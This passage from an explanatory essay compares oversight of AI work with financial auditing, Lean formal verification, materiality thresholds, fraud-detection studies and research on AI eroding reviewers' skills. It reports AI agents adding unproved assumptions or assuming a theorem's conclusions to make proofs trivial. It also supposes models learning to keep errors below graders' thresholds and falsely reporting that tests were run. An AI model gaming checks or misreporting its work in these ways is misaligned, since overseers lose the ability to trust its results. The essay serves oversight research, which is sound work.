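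Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Developers might study the work just before the meeting, so the notice has to be short. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might hesitate to fail it, and competition might push companies to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues suggest government mandates and rules that stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

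Individual developers could also take the blame for a company's decision to automate faster than people can follow. The proposal therefore makes understanding a shared responsibility and bars retaliation against participants.

Some AI researchers want to fully automate AI research, including the reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that AI review is good enough. This precaution is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that human understanding would catch the errors that matter most.

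The audits also have the same two weaknesses as other random samples. Auditors can't select a secret project that isn't on their list, although such a project would be hard to hide because advanced AI research needs so much computing. And if a pilot finds no gaps in the developers' understanding, the developers may understand their work well or the auditors may be bad at recognizing gaps. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell from their pilot which explanation was correct.

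Even when a team deserves to pass the audit, the pass isn't evidence that its work is correct. The grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so a team could explain its experiment clearly and still have reached the wrong conclusion.

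## Checking everything and deciding which errors matter

An overseer who could check every step of a piece of work would not need to sample it or guess where its errors are. Computers can now check every step of some very long mathematical proofs, and audit software can read every transaction in a company's records. But people still have to define a correct result and decide which reported problems deserve their time.

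### A proof of 15,000 pages

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem called the classification of finite simple groups lists them. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages.

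Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked version of the proof. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical definitions, statements and proofs.

A small program, the kernel, checks every inference in a Lean proof. Suppose a lemma (a result used to prove a larger one) applies only to groups with an even number of elements. In an ordinary proof, an author might use the lemma without mentioning this condition because the group obviously meets it. In Lean, the author must prove that the number is even, or the kernel rejects the step. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but Lean can show whether a theorem depends on any of these placeholders.

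In the attention-times-detection formula, a(i) is therefore 1 at every step, and d(i) is very close to 1 for errors of logic, though not exactly 1, because the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that someone had produced with help from AI. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the same file also got past a week-old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. An AI specialized in security then helped them find more bugs in the kernel, and the independent checker caught all of those. Using two separately written checkers is therefore much safer than using one, as long as both are up to date.

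### Errors that did little harm

Most of the problems Axiom found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Another 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call noteworthy.

*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project on parts of the same proof, suggests why most errors did so little harm. It describes a lemma that is false as printed because it omits the condition that a certain number is odd. Where the author uses the lemma, however, an earlier result has already shown that the number is odd. In another case, two books print M in a definition where they need H, but the proof that relies on the definition shows which letter the authors meant. In both cases, the reasoning was sound but was written down incorrectly.

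Other small errors took more work to repair. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a lemma stating that two quantities are equal. Axiom's agents found a case where one is 1 but the equation requires 2. Changing the equals sign to an inequality fixed the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equality, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof.

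The largest problem was in a 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, an important part of the classification. The proof assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always leads to groups in the same family, but the agents found counterexamples. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was flawed. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification and proved the theorem another way.

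These results had been in use for decades, so specialists had probably already found most of the errors that would make a theorem false. New work by AI has not had this scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026. None of the three came with Lean code.

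The kernel rejects a proof with a harmless misprint just as it rejects one with a fatal gap, so someone still has to work out which kind of error it is. The error's size doesn't settle this, because a sign error that breaks the proof can be as small as a misprint.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement in the code, and the kernel can't check whether that is the statement people meant. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The attempt looks right, but it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

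People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. In the FormaTheoria project, the AI system once put a theorem's conclusions among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. The system discovered the mistake only when it couldn't use the theorem in a later proof. Axiom's agents also added assumptions that they had not proved, and the company had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that relied on them.

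Axiom's final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The Xena post reports that, as of November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. It calls the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would normally be false and so impossible to prove. This argument doesn't work for a definition that is too broad, because adding extra groups to the list only makes the theorem easier to prove.

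Even so, the check leaves people only about one line in 7,700 to read, and they know which lines those are. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) makes this easier by putting its formal statement in a separate file, so that readers can judge it without reading the proof. But readers still have to search the 5,600 lines for errors without knowing where to look.

Readers also have to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. For about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

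The gap is wider for an overseer who wants to know whether a model's written reasoning is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof. Lean's kernel accepted this proof, but the written one was still wrong. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found similar differences in Anthropic's Lean proof, which proves the theorem but includes some intermediate results that cover only special cases of those in the papers it follows.

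Checking a written argument one step at a time can also produce false alarms. The system in *LeanSide* (2026), which translates students' proofs into Lean, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), a formal check is strong evidence about a written step only if it targets the right step and translates it faithfully.

### Reading every transaction

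Auditors can also check everything in a limited sense. In full-population testing, software runs a set of tests on every entry in a company's books instead of a sample. It might flag payments just below an approval limit or entries made at midnight.

Unlike Lean, which checks whether each inference is valid, these tests only identify unusual entries, such as one made at midnight. The software lists the entries that failed a test, called exceptions, and someone has to find out whether anything is wrong with them.

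*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how long such a list can be. It compared auditors' usual rules with a statistical method and several language models on 5,000 simulated journal entries, 50 of which were anomalies.

| Method | Entries flagged | Real anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard audit rules | 992 | 50 | 942 |
| Isolation Forest (statistical method) | 219 | 50 | 169 |
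| GPT-5-mini | 516 | 50 | 466 |
| Gemma 7B | 118 | 50 | 68 |
| Mistral 8B | 60 | 48 | 12 |

The standard rules caught every anomaly, but only one in 20 flagged entries was an actual anomaly. Investigating every flagged entry at 15 minutes each would take 248 hours. At the same flagging rate, a company with a million entries would have almost 200,000 to investigate. Its auditors could rank these by risk or sample them at random, but they would still be choosing which entries to investigate, as they did before the software checked them all.

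Better software shortens the list considerably. Mistral 8B flagged 60 exceptions, which would take only 15 hours to check, but it missed two anomalies. Gemma 7B caught those two as well but flagged 58 more entries in total. Whether catching them is worth another 14 or 15 hours depends on how much they matter, which the counts don't show.

Real fraud may be harder to catch than these simulated anomalies. Kadir and colleagues also tested the models on a real company's records, but had no independent list of the anomalies. They used the standard rules to make the answer key, so those results mainly show how closely the models' output matches that of the rules.

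### Tools that auditors built or inherited

Even an auditor with only one exception to consider may not follow it up. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment by Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold and colleagues in which 173 audit practitioners each saw the results of a data analysis of a company's sales. Most of the data fitted the company's finances and industry trends, but one part didn't, which could have been a sign of fraud.

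In one version of the scenario, the participant had developed the analysis. In another, the participant had inherited an analysis that someone else developed. In the third, the participant had inherited it along with a detailed memo on how it was developed. The participants then estimated what the company's sales should have been and decided whether more work was needed.

Among those who had developed the analysis, 54% said more work was needed and raised this with their supervisor or the company's managers. Among those who had inherited it, only 34% of those with the memo and 26% of those without it called for more work.

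The first difference is large, but the second is less certain. If the three groups were about the same size, the memo changed about five people's decisions, which could easily be chance. AlphaGalileo describes the memo's benefit as significant, but that may refer to something else the study measured, such as whether participants used the suspicious data in their estimates.

This was close to a directed test, because the warning was already in the results and nobody had to search thousands of exceptions for it. Most people who supervise AI will also use checking tools that someone else built. If they react like these auditors, a tool that finds more errors may help less than its test scores suggest.

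### How auditors decide what is material

Auditors set a materiality threshold to separate the errors that matter from those that don't. They usually start with a percentage, commonly 5% of profit before tax, 0.5% of total assets or 1% of revenue. The international standard on materiality, ISA 320, doesn't prescribe any of these and leaves the choice to the auditor's judgement. That choice can triple the threshold. For a company with a profit of $20 million on revenue of $300 million, the profit rule gives $1 million and the revenue rule gives $3 million.

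Suppose the auditor chooses $1 million. If she designed her tests to find only errors above that amount, she could miss several errors of $600,000. She therefore uses a lower working threshold, which ISA 320 calls performance materiality. If she sets it at $750,000, she has a margin for errors that add up and for errors she doesn't find. She also has to do more work, because by the rule of three she needs about 120 selections from receivables of $30 million instead of 90.

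She also keeps a list of the misstatements she finds, leaving out only those that are clearly trivial. Suppose the list has four, in different accounts, each overstating profit by $280,000. None is close to $1 million, but together they come to $1.12 million. The company has to correct at least some of them before she can approve the accounts without reservation.

A percentage can't settle the matter alone, however. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the main American guidance in SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which rejects relying exclusively on numerical thresholds. As Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* explains, an auditor may use 5% as a first assumption but must then consider all the relevant circumstances. Under the bulletin, a small misstatement may be material if it:

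- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in the company's earnings trend;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- makes the company appear to comply with a regulation or a loan agreement;
- increases managers' pay;
- conceals an illegal transaction.

Suppose the company in the example has a bank loan that requires a profit of at least $19.9 million. The auditor finds an error that overstates profit by $200,000, which is 1% of profit and a fifth of her threshold. Without the error, the profit is $19.8 million, and the bank can demand its money back. Investors would want to know that, so the error is material.

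The SEC wrote the bulletin partly because companies were exploiting the thresholds. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complaining that some companies deliberately kept their errors below a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial. The bulletin therefore treats intentional misstatements more strictly. An auditor who discovers one may have to report it to the company's managers and audit committee even if the amount is small.

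Experts at a meeting 25 years after the guidance was published saw no need to change it, though some thought that people needed better training in applying it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024).

### What makes an error by an AI serious

An auditor can add an error in inventory to one in receivables because both are measured in money, but an overseer has no common unit for a spelling mistake and a missing password check. The harm an AI's error does may also have nothing to do with its size.

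Ranking errors by the amount of text they affect can put them in the wrong order. A model could misspell a word in 200 of a program's comments without changing how the program works, because comments are notes that the computer ignores. A false step in a physics solution with the right answer takes up only a line or two. It does no harm to someone who needs only the answer, but it can mislead an engineer who reuses the step with different numbers, or a developer who trains another model on the solution. The change that Anthropic's automated reviewer caught was a single line, but it would have stopped a service from verifying its users.

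Auditors' definition of materiality is more useful here than their percentages. An overseer can ask whether an error would change what someone does with the work. But this requires knowing who will use the work and how, and a model's answer may be used by people or in ways that nobody expected.

One way to estimate an error's importance is to count how much other work depends on the faulty part. Lean makes this easy because it records which results each proof uses. In the FormaTheoria project, Nie and colleagues traced 30,298 definitions and theorems behind one major result, and 6,016 of them directly used the same definition. A reviewer with limited time should probably read that definition first.

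theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting online, describes what can happen when a reader doesn't set priorities in this way. A reader, whom the mathematician suspected of using AI, correctly reported an error in a lemma that the paper didn't need. The same reader missed a mistake in a definition on which all the later results relied. The paper's referee had apparently missed it too.

Counting dependencies has weaknesses. The results that use a faulty lemma may not need the part that is wrong, as with the lemma that left out the word "odd". And a security check that appears only once in a program may be the most important line in it.

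Another approach is to grade errors by type. Craven's *On Tensor Products of Simple Modules for Simple Groups, Errata* sorts corrections to a mathematics paper into four grades of increasing seriousness: extra information, better wording, typographical errors, and errors in statements or proofs. These grades are easy to apply, but an error's type is only a rough guide to its consequences. Nie and colleagues found a published theorem that was false because one letter was in the wrong condition, a mistake that at first looks like a typographical error.

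Grades can also reflect expected harm. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use widely, rates software flaws from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much damage could follow. OpenAI's formula for deciding which review comments to report includes the cost that a correct comment would save. To use either method, someone must understand the system well enough to estimate the damage. Both methods can also go wrong when errors interact, since an attacker may be able to combine two flaws with low ratings to take over a whole system.

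A model can also exploit any grading system if its training penalizes errors by grade. It may learn to make errors that graders rate as minor, much as Levitt's companies kept theirs below 5%. This is a prediction based on how training works, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

A grade should probably depend on how an error came about as well as on its effects. If a model reports that it ran a test when it didn't, the program may still work perfectly. But the overseer now has a reason to doubt the model's other reports, just as a small deliberate misstatement gives an auditor a reason to doubt a company's managers.

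Auditors set their threshold before they start testing, and overseers could similarly decide in advance which parts of a program to read first. Even without knowing where the errors are, they may be able to say where an error would do the most damage, such as in the code that checks passwords, moves money or deletes data. They would still need some random checks, because this approach would miss places whose importance nobody has recognized.

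## What expert auditors notice and what audits miss

Researchers can't estimate how many frauds auditors miss from a list of the ones they exposed, just as they couldn't tell from OpenAI's count of new Linux flaws how many were left. They need a group of companies that were searched for fraud much harder than usual. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, created such a group by accident.

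### How much fraud goes undetected

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large US listed companies also used Andersen, and they all came under suspicion. These companies had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems they might inherit. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched the same companies for the next scandal.

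In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Andersen's collapse was unexpected, so the extra scrutiny that followed couldn't have deterred these frauds.

The estimate depends on two assumptions:

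1. Before the collapse, fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies.
2. After the collapse, all of the fraud at former Andersen clients came to light.

If both are true, then:

normal detection rate = share of other companies with exposed fraud / share of former Andersen clients with exposed fraud

Suppose fraud came to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients. The true rate would then be 6% in both groups, and normal scrutiny would have caught a third of the fraud. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the share caught is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines frauds that auditors exposed with restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. Across four measures of misconduct, the estimates ranged from 0.29 to 0.52.

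Good evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies. In the three years before the collapse, they were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of misconduct or its warning signs. The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference. The later result also suggests that the scrutiny uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

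The assumption that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients is almost certainly false, but correcting it would only lower the estimate. If the scrutiny exposed 80% of the fraud, the normal detection rate would be about 0.26 (0.8 × 0.33).

Normal detection could look worse than it is because a restatement doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, and there were 168 restatements but only 21 frauds that auditors exposed. A suspicious new auditor might insist on correcting a borderline judgement that most auditors would accept. Dyck and colleagues also use "fraud" loosely, because companies usually settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to mislead. In this loose sense, they estimate that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

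The people who investigated Andersen's former clients knew which companies to suspect, but not which accounts were false. Even this limited guidance seems to have roughly tripled the share of misconduct that was detected. Someone who looks hard enough could therefore probably recognize much of the fraud that normally goes undetected.

### Who finds the fraud

Fraud is often discovered because someone who already knows about it reports it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15%, managers' reviews 13%, and external audits only about 3%.

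More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. These people may have seen a forged invoice or been asked for a bribe, so they could tell investigators where to look.

The figure for external audits is a poor measure of how well they work, because they aren't designed mainly to find this kind of fraud. Theft or misuse of company assets featured in 90% of the cases, and the median loss across all cases was $104,000, far below the $1 million materiality threshold in the earlier example. False financial statements, which external auditors do look for, featured in only 6% of the cases, though their median loss was $1 million. The frauds that external auditors found were also larger than most, with a median loss of more than $300,000. The data exclude frauds that audits deterred or that nobody discovered.

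In 89% of the cases, the perpetrators tried to conceal what they had done, and in 39% they created false paper documents. An auditor could select a fraudulent payment and find an invoice that looks genuine. In the attention-times-detection formula, attention a(i) is then 1, but detection d(i) may still be low.

### Recognizing a pattern from a few clues

Some misstatements leave several clues that each look harmless. For example, a company's sales might jump in the last week of the year, a few distributors might get extra time to pay, and their warehouses might fill up. Together, these clues suggest channel stuffing, in which a company pushes more goods onto its distributors than they can sell so that it can record the sales early. Audit teams divide up the work, so one auditor may see only one or two of the clues.

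Jacqueline Hammersley tested whether expertise helps in this situation, first in her doctoral thesis, *Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors* (2003), and then in a 2006 article. She planted a misstatement in a case and gave auditors either the full pattern of clues or only part of it. All the auditors were industry specialists, but only some specialized in the industry in the case.

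Specialists in the right industry could fill in a partial pattern. They understood the planted misstatement better, judged the risk higher and proposed tests that would efficiently reveal whether it was there. Specialists from other industries didn't recognize what the pattern meant even when they saw all of it.

When the outsiders saw part of the pattern, they also raised their estimate of the overall risk of misstatement, but the tests they proposed didn't focus on the misstatement Hammersley had planted. They had noticed that something was wrong without locating it, like a model that gives an answer a low score but can't identify the error.

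Specialist knowledge can therefore partly replace a pointer. The right specialists worked out where to look from clues that meant little to other experienced auditors, so their knowledge raises a(i) as well as d(i). But that knowledge was narrow, and an overseer who can supervise a model's work in one field may be much less useful in a neighbouring one.

This advantage is harder to find in real audits. In *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, Minutti-Meza (2010) matched the clients of specialist auditors with other auditors' clients of similar industry, size and performance, and found no significant difference in audit quality. One possible reason is that auditors work in teams, so a non-specialist can ask a colleague. Another is that Hammersley knew exactly what her auditors were supposed to find, while researchers studying real audits have no list of the misstatements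 each audit missed and can judge quality only indirectly.

### A warning about the wrong problem

Auditors can also respond badly to a warning that seems relevant. Goizueta Newsroom, a publication of Emory University's business school, describes an experiment by Kathryn Kadous and colleagues with 54 audit seniors, who plan and supervise much of the work in an audit. The seniors had more than three years' experience on average.

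The seniors planned how to audit the revenue of an imaginary company. The case was modelled on a real one and contained clues to two kinds of fraud involving a small group of distributors. One was channel stuffing, and the other was bill-and-hold sales, which a company records while the goods are still in its own warehouse. The clues were strong enough for an auditor to form a specific suspicion and test it.

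Some of the seniors also learned that the company had a serious weakness in its safeguards for recording revenue. The rest were told that the results from tests of those safeguards weren't ready yet. Seniors who knew about the weakness judged the risk of fraud to be higher and made significantly more changes to the audit plan. But most of the changes increased sample sizes, and few targeted particular risks. Their plans took more work and were no more effective at uncovering the fraud.

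Larger samples are a weak response. Suppose the company has 400 customers and the fraud involves four of them. A random sample of 40 customers has a 34% chance of including at least one of the four. Doubling the sample to 80 raises the chance to 59%. An auditor who suspects the distributors with unusual year-end orders could check all four. She would also know to ask whether the goods had left the warehouse, which a routine invoice check might not reveal.

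The seniors were warned about a weakness in the right part of the accounts, but it was unrelated to the planted fraud, so the experiment does not show whether an accurate warning would have helped. The seniors also worked alone, while in a real audit a more experienced colleague might have improved their plans.

Partly relevant warnings are probably common in AI oversight, because a critic may report a real but minor problem near a serious one.

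### Asking about a problem nobody has mentioned

Auditors learn a lot by questioning a company's staff, who may prefer not to mention bad news. Specific questions make it harder to leave things out. In a psychology experiment, people selling an iPod with a fault they knew about were more likely to reveal it when a buyer asked, "What problems does it have?" than when the buyer asked a general question or suggested that it had no problems.

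*Testing an Intervention to Improve Audit Inquiry Quality*, a preliminary paper by Buchanan, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), examines what leads auditors to ask better questions. In the study, 71 auditors questioned a company's financial controller over video about whether its best-selling product had become obsolete. Experienced accountants played the controller. They answered truthfully but revealed bad news only when an auditor asked for it.

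Only one of the three groups of auditors knew that a competitor had just launched a product that might be better. Before the meeting, one of the other two groups had to write down facts the controller might know that would mean the client's product was obsolete.

Auditors who knew about the competitor asked 89% of their questions specifically about the product at risk, compared with 75% for those who didn't know and 91% for those who had made the list. Making a list therefore made auditors' questions about as specific as the warning did. It didn't make them more suspicious beforehand, since they rated the chance of obsolescence about the same as auditors who hadn't made a list.

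The list had less effect on how boldly auditors asked questions. Auditors with the list planned to ask more questions that assumed there was a problem, but they often softened them in the meeting. Such questions made up 21% of their questions, compared with 19% among auditors without the list and 29% among those who knew about the competitor.

The auditors already knew which product to ask about and what might be wrong with it, so all three groups had a good deal of direction. The main results also concern the auditors' questions, and better questions don't guarantee that auditors will discover the problem. Still, the technique takes little effort and needs no advance knowledge of the error. Like Bowlin's prompt to think about managers' plans, it helped people use knowledge they already had. An overseer could apply it to a model's work by listing what would be true if the model's conclusion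 were wrong, then checking for those things. This would work only for kinds of error the overseer can imagine.

### Whether models can supply the expertise

A model that has read thousands of company reports might recognize patterns that a non-specialist would miss. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, tested this with 84 cases in which the SEC had taken action over misleading accounts. They gave eight models three tasks with different amounts of help:

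| What the model sees | What it has to decide | GPT-5.5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and corrected accounts, with managers' explanation of the results | Whether the explanation is misleading | 100% | 100% |
| A description of the misconduct | Which of five types it is | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| The company's own text | Whether it is misleading | 4.1% | 24.5% |

GPT-5.5 did much better when someone had already described the misconduct. Given only the company's text, it flagged just 12 of the 294 passages as misleading. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason at length, flagged 72.

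These scores aren't directly comparable, despite the striking gap, because one task involves choosing among five types of misconduct and the other is a yes-or-no question. Even the 52.2% is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common type would score 37%.

Every explanation and passage in the two yes-or-no tasks was misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would score 100% on both, and the benchmark can't measure false alarms. The perfect scores on the task with corrected accounts may only mean that models treat a correction as a sign of wrongdoing. GPT-5.5's accounts of what had really driven the results shared little wording with the reference answers, although shared wording is a crude measure of correctness. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave models certified answers in physics.

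The low scores on the companies' own text may also be due more to missing evidence than missing expertise. A company that recorded some sales too early might say that strong demand increased its sales, but an honest company with strong demand could write the same sentence. Without the sales records, even an expert may have no good reason to call the sentence misleading, especially since most such sentences in company reports are presumably true.

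A human auditor would ask for those records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test how auditors request more evidence and revise their views. Its scores therefore better indicate what a model can detect by reading a company's report than how it would perform as an auditor with access to the books.

Progress is also hard to measure. A 2025 benchmark that Liu and colleagues summarize used real financial tables and artificial transactions. Models found some of the errors but struggled to explain them, cite the relevant accounting standard and correct the accounts. AuditFraudBench uses different tasks, so we can't compare scores on the two benchmarks to measure how much models have improved. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, but more capable models didn't reliably do better within AuditFraudBench. GPT-5.5 scored the same on the companies' own text as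 an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Whether using AI weakens the overseer

People who rely on models to find errors may get worse at finding errors themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studies the closely related question of whether people who work with AI learn enough to supervise it.

In one study, researchers asked 52 software developers, most with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's main ideas and on reading and finding errors in code that used it.

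According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Developers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, an assistant that prevents errors also deprives developers of practice at finding them.

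Developers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. In three, developers asked for explanations or otherwise worked to understand the code, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they left more of the writing or debugging to the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. But developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. Each pattern also included only a few people.

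Other experiments found that people did worse on their own after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant for part of the session. When they later worked without it, those people solved fewer problems and gave up more readily than the others. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. How much they reasoned for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help.

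There is also evidence that AI can improve people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several trials, including one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

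Another trial in Fan's review tested two versions of the same AI tutor on about 1,000 high-school maths students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than other students on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. The other version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm on the exam. The patterns Shen and Tamkin observed also suggest that an assistant's design affects what people learn, but this trial is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

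*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) similarly proposes that doctors diagnosing cancer could learn from an AI's judgements as well as from their own experience. A critic might train an overseer in the same way by explaining why a particular line is wrong, especially if the overseer has to search for the error before seeing the explanation.

Most of these studies test whether people learn something new, while an experienced overseer could lose a skill they already have. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study across several hospitals in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their hospitals introduced AI. Nobody tells the doctors where to look, so their task resembles the overseer's job more than a quiz does. But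 the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so changes in their patients or workload could explain some of the decline. In another study the paper cites, AI assistance helped people while they had it, and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards.

A decline like the one in colonoscopy could go unnoticed because the combined results might still look good. Suppose a model catches 60% of the errors in some code, and a reviewer working independently catches 30%. Together they catch 72%. If the reviewer's own rate falls to 24%, the two still catch nearly 70%, far more than the reviewer caught alone. But the chance of catching any kind of error that the model always misses has fallen by a fifth, from 30% to 24%.

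Fan points out that AI companies' usage records cover the tasks people do and what they produce with AI, but not what they can do without it. To learn that, a company has to test its reviewers separately. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose wouldn't be enough, because explaining a familiar project is easier than finding an unknown error in it. To measure that skill, the company could plant errors in some work, ask reviewers to find them without AI, and repeat the test every few months with new errors.
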